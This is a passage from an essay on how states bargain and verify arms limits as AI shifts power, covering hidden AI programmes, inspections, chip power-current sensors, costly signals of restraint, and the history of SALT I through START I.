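Governments could watch more directly for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If evaluators repeated the experiment with each new model, a sudden rise in the speed-up would suggest that research was about to accelerate. The experiment would miss an improvement in choosing what to research, though, because participants work on a set task with a result that a computer can measure.

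None of these measures shows whether a new ability would change the military balance. A government worried about its submarines could regularly test whether the best available AI can find them using the kinds of data a rival could collect. If detection suddenly improved, the government would have reason to assume the rival could soon do the same, and could change its patrols or reopen talks. The test would miss a method that relied on a sensor only the rival had.

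## Finding out what a rival has not released

A government can test whether the best public AI would find its submarines, but it cannot test a system that its rival keeps secret. Powell's and Krainin's limits on the power shifts that bargaining can settle assume that both states know each other's chance of winning. When they don't, war can start over a shift within those limits.

### Why a state may risk a refusal

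Suppose war would destroy 20 per cent of the stake, and a state has to make an offer to a rival whose strength it does not know. If the rival has only the AI that everyone can see, it has a 40 per cent chance of winning and will accept no less than 32 per cent of the stake (40 per cent of the 80 per cent left after a war). If it also has a powerful unreleased system, its chance is 60 per cent and it will accept no less than 48 per cent.

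If the first state offers its rival 48 per cent, it always avoids war and keeps 52. If it offers 32, it keeps 68 when the rival is weak, but the offer leads to war when the rival is strong, and that war would give the first state only 32 on average. If the first state thinks there is a one in four chance that the rival has a hidden system, the lower offer is worth 59 on average, compared with 52 for the higher one. It therefore makes the lower offer and accepts a 25 per cent chance of war.

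If war would destroy 20 per cent of the stake, a state would make the generous offer when it put the chance that its rival had a hidden system above about 44 per cent. If war would destroy 40 per cent, that threshold would fall to about 23 per cent.

It also matters how much the hidden system would help the rival. If it raised the rival's chance of winning only from 40 to 45 per cent, the state would make the generous offer once it thought the chance that the rival had one was above about 17 per cent. Gradual progress helps because any single advance a rival hides is small, but it helps less if the rival can hide one advance after another.

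### Why more rounds may not reveal a rival's strength

In repeated bargaining, every answer a rival gives is evidence of how much it can tolerate, though this may not solve the problem. *Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship* (Gieczewski, 2023, preliminary draft) models a relationship in which one side makes a demand in each round and the other either accepts it or ends the relationship for good, for example by going to war. Only the responding side knows how bad ending the relationship would be for it.

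The economist Jean Tirole showed in 2016 that if the responding side's tolerance is fixed, the first side repeats the same demand in every round rather than raising it after each acceptance. The first side already weighed the gain from asking for slightly more against the risk of a refusal when it chose its opening demand, and an acceptance does not change that comparison.

Gieczewski finds that a little unpredictability can overturn this result. Suppose the responding side's usual limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 40 per cent of the stake. In each round, the limit moves up or down at random by as much as 2 points, perhaps because of domestic politics that outsiders cannot see. A demand of 18 per cent is always safe. A demand of 19 per cent fails only if the usual limit is close to 20 and the round is unusually bad, a probability of about 0.6 per cent. The demanding side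 gains a point for a very small risk, and after an acceptance it has the same reason to ask for slightly more.

If the responding side does not look ahead, the demands keep growing until it quits. Unlike the declining state in Fearon's model, it has not become weaker in the meantime. If it does look ahead, it may treat a small increase as a sign of much larger ones and quit early, which can deter the other side from escalating. This deterrent can fail if the responding side cannot see the demands clearly.

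States may also conceal what they can tolerate. Gieczewski contrasts his model with older research on workers who hold back effort so that their employer won't raise the target. In some of those models, the employer never learns what the worker can do. A government whose AI programme is behind could similarly reject a limit it would welcome, because accepting quickly would show that it had nothing in reserve. Its rival would learn little from the refusal, since a government with a strong secret programme might refuse too.

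### When a state attacks on suspicion

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued that imperfect information about whether a rival is secretly building up its forces can lead to preventive war. If a state could see every build-up, it could deter its rival from starting one by threatening certain punishment. Coe and Vaynman write in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this model produces a build-up, or a war to prevent one, only when one side cannot fully observe what the other has chosen.

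Suppose the declining state would lose 15 per cent of the stake if its rival secretly built up its AI, and 3 per cent if it carried out sabotage that reliably stopped the build-up. Sabotage is then worthwhile if the chance of a build-up is above 20 per cent. The state initially puts that chance at 30 per cent, and its spies then find nothing.

If the spies find nothing but would have found a real build-up half the time, the chance that the rival has one falls to about 18 per cent and the state holds back. If they would have found it only a quarter of the time, the chance falls only to about 24 per cent and the state attacks, although in roughly three out of four such cases the rival has built nothing.

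The United States reasoned much like this before it invaded Iraq in 2003. Coe and Vaynman report that American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence of active weapons programmes. The agencies presumed that the programmes existed and that they had found so little because Iraq was skilled at concealment. Iraq had in fact suspended its programmes by 1996.

### How far unreleased AI runs ahead

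Three cases from 2026 give an idea of how long AI companies have a system before the public can use it or learn what it can do.

METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March and added the result to its public chart on 8 May, at least five weeks later. The model's time horizon was at least 16 hours, compared with about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

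On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" level of cyber capability, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI began giving selected customers access on 3 September, almost four weeks later. The public version refused advanced hacking requests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so ordinary customers could not find out what the model could do without that restriction.

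In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), published on 6 October, OpenAI shared 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released. It had also used this model for its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians could check the manuscripts, some of which may contain errors, but could not test the model.

These cases suggest gaps of at least one or two months. They may understate the problem, because we know about them only because companies chose to publish something, and a military programme might announce nothing.

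A delay matters more when power is shifting faster. If power shifted by half a point a month, two months of secrecy would hide only one point. If it shifted by 3 points a month, nine months of secrecy would hide 27. A rival that learned of the progress only at the end would see a sudden jump, even though the technology had improved steadily.

Fighting at that point would not prevent the shift, because it has already happened. The danger is greater earlier, when the declining state suspects a secret programme and has to choose between a generous offer, a less generous one that might fail, and sabotage.

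### What outsiders can see

Large AI projects need buildings, electricity and specialised equipment, which are hard to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking for secret data centres using satellite and infrared images and suppliers' records. Inspectors could then visit suspicious sites, and cameras could show whether anyone removed or tampered with the chips.

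These methods would have trouble with a well-guarded site that was underwater or otherwise hidden. They would also have trouble with training spread across many small sites, a technique that Baker and colleagues say is increasingly successful.

Even with a complete count of a rival's chips, a state could work out only the most computing the rival could do. It still would not know how capable the rival's AI is, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

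Outsiders also cannot tell from a building what its owner uses the AI for. The owner could use the same data centre to answer customers' questions by day and run automated AI research at night. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say it is difficult to verify a claim that covers every use of a model, because inspectors would first need enough access to be sure they knew about every copy in use.

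### The dilemma of letting inspectors in

A state could remove much of this uncertainty by giving its rival's inspectors access. Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely do. Inspections have to show enough to assure the inspecting side that its rival is complying, but they may also reveal weaknesses, such as how to attack a base or how few weapons a state has. If they reveal too much, the inspecting side may do better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement.

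They call the first condition the transparency requirement. Suppose a state gets a reward worth 10 in each round for complying with an arms limit, measured against what it would have if its rival caught and punished it. In their model, the reward has to satisfy (leaving out discounting and the cost of cheating)

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG,

where S is the reward, G is what a successful secret programme would be worth, λ is the chance that the programme succeeds within a round, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect an unfinished one.

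If a secret programme has a 10 per cent chance of success in each round and success would be worth 60, inspectors need to detect at least 56 per cent of such programmes to make cheating unattractive. If faster progress raises the chance to 15 per cent and nothing else changes, they need to detect 88 per cent.

The second condition, the security requirement, limits how open a state can safely be. Suppose that access thorough enough for a detection rate above 70 per cent would also make it worthwhile for the inspecting side to attack. A deal is then possible in the first case but not in the second. Faster AI progress could therefore rule out an agreement even if inspectors did not get worse at their work.

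Coe and Vaynman argue that a deal would always be possible, however tempting cheating was, if inspections revealed nothing a rival could exploit. This adds to Debs and Monteiro's explanation of war. Secrecy leads to war only because the inspecting side cannot promise not to use what it learns, so the information problem partly depends on a commitment problem.

Debs and Monteiro thought inspectors could not prove that Iraq had no weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors with permanent access to every relevant site could have satisfied the United States, and that American investigators managed a similar search after the invasion. Saddam Hussein refused such access because the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and inspectors would have had to enter the palaces where he lived and question members of the office that guarded him. American officials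 mistook his reluctance for proof that he was hiding weapons.

A government might also refuse AI inspections for reasons unrelated to cheating. Its data centres may hold trade secrets, citizens' data or military software, and inspectors could learn how to sabotage the centres.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could be confident of noticing one. No similar agreement covered aircraft, because a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Britain opposed the inspections that such a limit would have required, partly to hide how low its stocks of war material were.

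Large AI data centres, like battleships, are big and slow to build. The work inside them is more like aircraft production, because the same chips can switch between civilian and military uses within minutes. A limit on the number of large data centres would therefore be much easier to verify than a limit on what states do with them.

States can also limit the secrets that inspectors might come across. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from other data centres and from sensitive military sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors visit only the largest clusters, under rules that protect trade secrets.

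### Sensors that reveal only what a treaty needs

One way to resolve the dilemma is to use a device that checks a single fact and reveals little else. Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for example, used a radiation detector to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable method for detecting possible harm in advance.

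Researchers have begun to test whether a sensor can show what kind of work an AI chip is doing. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip ran seventeen language models and various other programs. A classifier trained on labelled recordings could tell training from ordinary use of a model, and from work unrelated to AI, with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in those recordings.

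They also tried four ways of disguising training as ordinary use. The classifier caught at least 99 per cent of cases for three disguises it had not been trained on, but only 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth, depending on the model. An additional test raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98 per cent.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried an approach that does not require inspectors to foresee how an operator might disguise forbidden work. The operator declares what work the chip will do, the inspectors record its supply current during that work, and a monitor later flags any current that looks different. The monitor detected all 188 episodes in which training was mixed with permitted work, usually within seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

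This approach depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the operator corrupted that recording, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Kimpson also used only one chip and a very small model, and did not test the monitor against an operator who had adapted to it.

False alarms would be a serious problem at a larger scale. One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip, but 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could monitor a random sample of 100 chips instead, which would produce about 11 an hour. If 5 per cent of all the chips were running hidden training, the sample would include at least one of those running it more than 99 per cent of the time.

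Sensors can also reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used similar physical signals to work out a model's design and even its weights. Their own classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one in every 256 measurements, so a coarser sensor might be accurate enough while revealing less. Someone would have to test that before a government relied on it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as feasible now, although it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all data entering and leaving a cluster of AI chips for inspectors to check later, but the device is so far only a schematic design.

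| Method | What it could show | What it might also expose | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and supplier records | Large data centres and their approximate size | Relatively little | States routinely use satellites to check arms treaties, but no AI treaty has used them |
| Visits by inspectors | Chips, buildings and hidden rooms | The layout and weak points of a site | Long practice with nuclear sites |
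| Current sensors | Whether a chip is training a model or doing other work | Possibly a model's design | Laboratory tests on one chip |
| Network recorders | Evidence of what a cluster was used for | Customers' data and trade secrets, if inspectors could read the recordings | Schematic design |
| Controls built into chips | Whether a chip obeys agreed limits | Depends on the design | Might take several years to develop |

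None of these methods measures how capable a model is. A sensor could confirm that a state had stopped training new models, but not that its existing ones were too weak to threaten its rival. Someone would have to test the models to find that out. Anthropic let METR, an independent organisation, study unreleased models. But a rival government's experts could use the same access to copy or sabotage the work.

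Two governments could instead appoint a neutral evaluator to report only whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold. This would expose less, but the evaluator would still have to know that each state had handed over its strongest model.

### Showing restraint when intentions are hidden

A state that knew everything about its rival's AI could still be wrong about what the rival would do with it. To find out how the United States could reassure its rivals about this, *Demonstrating Restraint* models four kinds of costly signal, meaning actions that might be convincing because they cost something:

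| Signal | When the state pays | Could it reassure a rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, such as a public promise | Only if it breaks its commitment | Yes, if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from dominance |
| Sunk cost, such as money spent on a gesture | At once, whatever it does later | No |
| Installment cost, such as the upkeep of a base | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Reducible cost, such as a deposit | At once, but it recovers the payment if it keeps its commitment | Yes, if the deposit is at least as large as the gain from dominance |

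Sunk and installment costs fail as signals because an aggressive government has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid an early war. It would bear those costs whenever a restrained government would, wait until it was strong enough, and then attack. The other two signals can work because they leave a government worse off if it attacks.

The penalty needed to deter a government from breaking its promise could be enormous. If an aggressive government valued dominance at 40 per cent of everything at stake, a penalty of 10 per cent would not restrain it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and foreign governments might no longer be able to. A deposit that looks huge today could also become trivial if AI made the country much richer.

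*Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The United States could leave them there indefinitely because it could still use them. But a state with a decisive advantage might be able to recover them by force.

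A large enough penalty deters aggressive and restrained governments alike, so a rival still does not learn which kind it faces. In the model, only a restrained government would accept the penalty if an aggressive one would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused, but that preference seems unusual.

A rival's intentions can also change. Suppose a declining state would lose 20 per cent of the stake by fighting a preventive war, and 80 per cent if a dominant rival attacked it. It will then stay at peace only if it thinks the chance of its rival turning aggressive is at most one in four. If each election had a 10 per cent chance of producing an aggressive government that then stayed in power, the total chance would exceed one in four after three elections. But Jane Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that the uncertainty created by unrest or a new leader can also enable arms control, according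 to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

The United States could take more modest steps now, such as training its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, appointing officials with a record of restraint, or giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. A bill proposed in 2014, however, might not have covered a rapid attack by autonomous weapons, because it would have required the president to consult Congress only about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. New rules for secret AI weapons could also alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons were nearly ready.

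A state could go further and make itself unable to attack first, for example by building weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls this a foreclosure guarantee. The rival would have to verify that the weapons had this restriction and that no unrestricted ones existed elsewhere, which again raises the problem of proving that there is no secret programme.

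*Demonstrating Restraint* concludes that reassurance would be very difficult if rivals were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it against them. Reassurance would be easier if they doubted that such an advantage was possible, that the United States would gain it first, or that the United States would use it. Better inspections could therefore sometimes make reassurance harder, for example by showing a rival that the United States is about to gain an advantage the rival had doubted was possible.

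## How arms limits were renegotiated from SALT I to START I

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their long-range nuclear weapons from 1969 to 1991, while both kept improving those weapons. Their agreements are a well-documented case of rivals revising arms limits as technology changed.

| Agreement | Time in negotiation | What it mainly limited | American ceiling | Soviet ceiling | Planned duration |
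|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | 2½ years | Missile launchers | 1,710 | About 2,360 | 5 years |
| Vladivostok accord (1974) | 2 years | Missile launchers and bombers | 2,400 | 2,400 | Until the end of 1985 |
| SALT II (1979) | 6½ years, including Vladivostok | Missile launchers and bombers, with lower limits for those with multiple warheads | 2,400, then 2,250 | 2,400, then 2,250 | Until the end of 1985 |
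| START I (1991) | 9 years | Warheads, missiles and bombers | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | The same | 15 years |

### An unequal freeze in 1972

When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969, the United States had 1,054 long-range missiles on land and 656 on submarines, and had not added any for two years. The Soviet Union was adding about 200 land-based missiles a year, and its total rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks, according to the official history in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*.

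In May 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of missile launchers (silos on land and missile tubes on submarines) for five years. Under the terms, which the Department of State (1972) explained in a letter to Nixon, the United States could keep its 1,054 silos, and the Soviet Union could keep the about 1,618 it had built or begun. The United States could increase its submarine launchers from 656 to 710 and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, but each had to dismantle an older launcher for every one it added. The totals stayed at 1,710 for the United States and about 2,360 for the Soviet Union, or 38 per cent more.

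The United States accepted this because it was ahead in bombers and warheads, which the agreement did not limit. It had about three times as many of each. At the end of 1972, the two sides had almost the same total number of missile launchers and bombers, with 2,167 American and 2,247 Soviet. These figures come from Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1989*, a set of estimates from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation.

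On the same day, the two leaders signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date. It allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors per site, far too few to defend a whole country. If either side had built a nationwide defence, the other would have needed more missiles to be sure of retaliating, so a limit on defences made a limit on missiles easier to keep.

The ABM Treaty also covered technology that nobody had built yet. It defined a missile defence by its purpose, as "a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles", so a state could not get around the limit by deploying lasers instead of interceptors. The Interim Agreement, by contrast, limited only launchers and let both sides improve the missiles inside them. Even the ABM Treaty's broader definition was open to dispute, and in 1985 the Reagan administration claimed that the treaty allowed testing of new kinds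 of defence.

In 1974, the two governments reduced the ABM limit to one site with 100 interceptors. This was easy because each side gave up a site it had not started to build.

A deadline had less effect. In May 1972, the American delegation warned that the United States might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty if the two sides did not agree on more complete limits on offensive weapons within five years. The two sides missed the deadline, but the United States stayed in the treaty until 2002.

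### How the ceilings became equal

Talks on a longer-lasting agreement, SALT II, opened in November 1972. By then, equal ceilings were a political necessity in Washington. When Congress approved the Interim Agreement, it adopted Senator Henry Jackson's amendment asking that no future treaty limit the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. A treaty would need a two-thirds majority in the Senate, and Nixon's officials considered Jackson the key figure in getting it, according to the OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, part of the Pentagon's official history.

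The Soviet Union first tried to keep its higher number. In October 1974, Brezhnev proposed a ten-year limit of 2,400 launchers for his side and 2,200 for the United States, and said the difference would compensate for British and French submarine missiles. American plans called for only 1,976 launchers, and Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, did not think 200 more would give the Soviet Union a meaningful military advantage. He still advised President Ford to insist on equal numbers because of how Congress and the voters might react.

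Ford and Brezhnev met in Vladivostok the next month and agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. Each side could use up to 1,320 of these as launchers for missiles with multiple warheads. The Soviet Union also dropped its demand to be compensated for American forces based near its borders. Ford told his advisers that these levels were below every intelligence estimate of what the Soviet Union would otherwise build.

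At the end of 1974, the United States had about 2,100 missile launchers and bombers, and the Soviet Union had about 2,420. The Americans had therefore won the right to build about 300 more, but they never did, and by 1986 their total had fallen below 2,000.

The launcher ceilings moved against the Soviet Union, the rising state. If a rising state renegotiates from strength, the terms should instead move in its favour as its power grows. But most of the Soviet gain in launchers came before the talks began. According to Norris and Cochran's figures, the Soviet Union had 23 per cent as many missile launchers and bombers as the United States in 1964, 82 per cent in 1969 and 104 per cent in 1972. By the time Nixon and Brezhnev signed the first agreement, Admiral Thomas Moorer, the highest-ranking American officer, already saw "relative strategic" parity, according to Time's *Arming to Disarm in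 the Age of Detente*.

The equal ceilings agreed at Vladivostok are weak evidence that rivals can renegotiate while power is still shifting, because they mostly recognised a parity that the Soviet Union had already reached. There is some reason to see them as an adjustment to a power shift. The Soviet Union's extra launchers in 1972 had offset an American lead in warheads and accuracy. By 1974, the Soviet Union was testing multiple-warhead missiles, so the American lead would shrink and the extra launchers were harder to justify. But Kissinger's advice to Ford suggests that domestic politics mattered more than the military balance.

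### Why a limit on launchers led to more warheads

An American missile submarine had 16 launchers, each holding one missile. The older missile, Polaris, could hit only one target, but its replacement, Poseidon, carried about ten multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which are warheads that can hit separate targets. A submarine with Poseidon missiles could therefore attack about 160 targets instead of 16, but it still counted as 16 launchers under the Interim Agreement.

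American officials understood when they signed the SALT I agreement that it did not prohibit fitting Poseidon missiles into existing submarines, or the three-warhead Minuteman III into existing silos. The Department of State said this in its letter to Nixon.

Norris and Cochran's estimates show the result:

| End of year | American missile launchers and bombers | American warheads | Soviet missile launchers and bombers | Soviet warheads |
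|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2,109 | 4,986 | 1,739 | 1,815 |
| 1972 | 2,167 | 7,873 | 2,247 | 2,573 |
| 1979 | 2,086 | 10,800 | 2,548 | 6,571 |
| 1986 | 1,957 | 12,386 | 2,526 | 10,108 |

From 1972 to 1986, the United States increased its warheads by 57 per cent while its launchers and bombers declined in number. The Soviet Union nearly quadrupled its warheads while its launchers and bombers increased by only 12 per cent. The Pentagon's published estimates were lower, partly because it counted fewer bomber weapons, but they show the same pattern, rising from about 5,700 American and 2,500 Soviet warheads in mid-1972 to 9,200 and 6,000 at the start of 1980.

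The Wilson Center's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* argues that SALT I spurred the arms race and led to a sizable build-up. The agreement's freeze on missile silos was probably only part of the cause, because the United States had begun deploying multiple warheads in 1970, two years before it signed. Multiple warheads were also cheap, and Arms Control Wonk (2016) quotes an argument that they were the only feasible response to the Soviet build-up because many members of Congress opposed more defence spending. But by barring new silos, the freeze made adding warheads to each missile the obvious way to expand.

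The two governments had missed the best time to ban multiple warheads. Talks planned for late 1968 began a year late. During that year, the United States successfully tested multiple warheads, five years ahead of the Soviet Union, according to *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article. In 1970, the United States proposed a ban on testing and deployment with on-site inspections. The Soviet Union rejected this and proposed banning production and deployment but not testing, which would have let it catch up with American technology.

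In 1973, the United States proposed a freeze on land-based missiles with multiple warheads, when it had about 350 of them and the Soviet Union had none. The Soviet Union successfully tested its first that August, and according to the Pentagon's history, there was then no chance it would accept any limit that preserved the American lead. A ban is easier to agree on before either side has the weapon, because neither has to give up a lead or a chance to catch up. If one country proposed a freeze on AI while it was ahead, its rivals would have the same objection.

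### Whether the extra warheads shifted power

Putting multiple warheads on each missile could reward the side that attacked first. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker has to use at least one missile for each silo it destroys. If each missile carries ten warheads and it takes two to destroy a silo, one missile can destroy up to five silos and the missiles in them.

James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, feared that this would eventually let the Soviet Union destroy 90 per cent of America's Minuteman missiles in their silos. Kissinger replied that the United States could still retaliate with its submarines and bombers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had judged in 1972 that such an attack would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible". Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) rejects the later claim that the Soviet build-up had left the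 United States open to a first strike.

If Kissinger was right, adding thousands of warheads hardly changed what either side could expect from a war. In the bargaining models' terms, the arsenals changed far more than the balance of power did. The period would then be a much easier test of step-by-step renegotiation than one in which AI helped a rival find missile submarines.

### Changing what the treaties counted

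Satellites could photograph missile silos but could not show how many warheads each missile carried. For SALT II, American negotiators developed a rule that if a side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile, regardless of how many it actually carried. Each side could watch the other's flight tests, so neither needed to look inside the other's missiles to apply the rule.

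The counting rule made cheating harder, but it could count single-warhead missiles toward the limit on multiple-warhead missiles. The Soviet Union objected because some of its SS-18s, the largest Soviet missiles, carried only one warhead. American officials worried that a badly drafted rule would also cover the single-warhead Minuteman II and use up part of the American allowance.

SALT II set three limits within the overall ceiling, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*. Each side could have up to 820 land-based missiles with multiple warheads, 1,200 such missiles on land, at sea and on aircraft combined, and 1,320 when bombers with long-range cruise missiles were included. The treaty also limited warheads per missile, with a maximum of ten on land-based missiles. The two sides could still add thousands of warheads, but the total was now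 limited.

The two sides also had to correct a vague rule about silos. The Interim Agreement banned converting silos for modern heavy missiles, but they could not agree on what "heavy" meant. The American delegation announced its own definition, which did not bind the Soviet Union. Both sides agreed that a silo's dimensions could grow by up to 15 per cent, but if its diameter and depth both grow by that much, its volume grows by 52 per cent.

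The Soviet Union then put the SS-19, with up to six warheads, into silos built for the SS-11. The new missile could carry about twice as much as the SS-11, but the Soviet Union broke no rule it had accepted. SALT II instead limited the growth in a silo's volume to 32 per cent. Like Schelling's example of "productivity", SALT I's wording let one side expand because the other could not show where the permitted range ended.

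### Observing SALT II without ratifying it

Negotiators took four and a half years to turn the Vladivostok accord into a treaty, mainly because the accord had not settled how to treat two weapons. The United States was developing long-range cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that bombers, ships or submarines could launch. The Soviet ambassador complained in 1975 that leaving them out of an agreement would give the Americans "11,000 free warheads". The Americans also wanted the new Soviet Backfire bomber to count towards the accord's ceiling, but the Soviet Union insisted that it was not meant for intercontinental attacks.

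President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. They counted bombers with long-range cruise missiles under the 1,320 limit. They left the Backfire bomber out of the treaty, and Brezhnev promised separately that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year.

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the United States never ratified SALT II. Carter and later Reagan still agreed to comply as long as the Soviet Union did, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Brezhnev made a similar promise.

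The limits on multiple warheads seem to have affected what both sides did. Norris and Cochran estimate that the Soviet Union had 818 land-based missiles with multiple warheads from 1984 to 1986, two below the limit of 820. The United States had 1,198 such missiles on land and at sea at the end of 1985, two below its limit of 1,200. It had retired the submarine *Sam Rayburn* that September to stay within the limit, since the vessel's 16 launchers would have put it 14 over.

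The overall ceiling had less effect. SALT II, reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, limited each side to 2,250 missile launchers and bombers from January 1981. The American total was already lower, but Norris and Cochran put the Soviet total above 2,500 throughout the early 1980s. Without ratification, the two governments kept some limits on further growth, but the Soviet Union did not make the required cuts. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation writes that both states honoured the treaty's terms until 1986, which overstates compliance if it includes the reductions.

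The two sides observed the SALT II limits for almost seven years, past the treaty's planned end in 1985. Each had a reason to comply because it could see the other's launchers and could expand its own forces if the other did. But compliance also depended on each leader's continuing consent. In May 1986, Reagan announced that the United States would no longer treat the limits as binding, and that November it exceeded the 1,320 limit by fitting cruise missiles to another bomber.

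### From satellites to inspectors

SALT I and SALT II both relied on "national technical means" to verify compliance, such as satellites and radars that each side operated itself. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or deliberately conceal weapons. This avoided inspections on either side's territory but limited what the two sides could agree to count.

During SALT I, the United States wanted to ban mobile land-based missiles because they would be hard to verify. The Soviet Union refused, so the American delegation dropped the demand and stated that it would regard their deployment as inconsistent with the agreement's aims. The Soviet Union had 45 truck-mounted SS-25 missiles by the end of 1985 and 170 by 1989.

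On-site inspection became possible after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles, the two sides inspected each other's missile bases and stationed inspectors outside a factory in each country.

Talks on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) began in June 1982. The Soviet Union broke them off at the end of 1983, after the United States began deploying new missiles in Europe, and returned in March 1985. Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed the treaty in July 1991. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. No more than 4,900 of those warheads could be on missiles, and no more than 1,100 on mobile land-based missiles.

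START I assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile and let inspectors check that number. The inspectors chose a missile, and the host opened the missile's nose so they could count the warheads. The host could cover the warheads first, so the inspectors learned how many there were without seeing their design. This was a practical answer to the dilemma Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspections that reveal enough to verify an agreement may also reveal enough to make the inspected state less secure.

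START I provided for twelve kinds of inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union also exchanged detailed lists of their forces and recordings of the data that missiles transmit during test flights. Inspectors stayed permanently outside factories that made mobile missiles, where they could count each missile as it left. The two countries could therefore limit mobile missiles instead of having to choose between banning them and leaving them unlimited.

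START I did not count every warhead. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, although it could carry many bombs and short-range missiles. Norris and Cochran estimate that an American bomber on alert carried an average of about 22 nuclear weapons. The counting rule favoured slow bombers over fast missiles, which were better suited to a surprise attack, but it also allowed each side to have well over the limit of 6,000 warheads.

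START I also dealt with the American complaint that had dominated SALT II. The Soviet Union agreed to halve the number of its heaviest missiles, from 308 to 154, and to cut the total weight its missiles could carry by 46 per cent. The United States had been trying to limit these weapons since 1972.

### What made revision possible

The United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after any attack, so neither had to fear that a bad bargain over a few hundred launchers would leave it defenceless. The weapons were also large and took years to build, so each government could judge fairly well what the other had and respond to a build-up before it mattered much. An AI agreement would lack this advantage if rivals could copy their best systems or improve them in secret.

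The old limits usually stayed in place while the two sides negotiated. The Interim Agreement was due to end in October 1977, but both governments announced that they would keep observing it, as they later did with SALT II. Without these temporary arrangements, the limits would have lapsed for nearly two years before SALT II was ready and for much longer before START I. The two sides had failed to agree on a formal extension in 1974, when Brezhnev offered to extend the Interim Agreement by three years and Nixon by two, but each added conditions that the other refused.

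Each revision also took longer as the two sides tried to limit more things. The Interim Agreement had eight short articles, while START I and its annexes ran to hundreds of pages. American officials also spent much of the time bargaining with one another. The Pentagon mainly wanted to limit how much weight Soviet missiles could carry, while Kissinger wanted to limit how many had multiple warheads. Schlesinger remarked that besides the Russians, "we are negotiating with the NSC", the White House's National Security Council.

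Better relations between the United States and the Soviet Union mattered more than their experience of negotiating. By the early 1980s, the two countries had more than ten years of practice at negotiating arms limits, yet they made little progress until Gorbachev came to power. The biggest cuts and the most intrusive inspections came at the end of the Cold War, when both sides wanted to reduce their rivalry. START I is therefore less useful as evidence about rivals who distrust each other and expect to keep competing.

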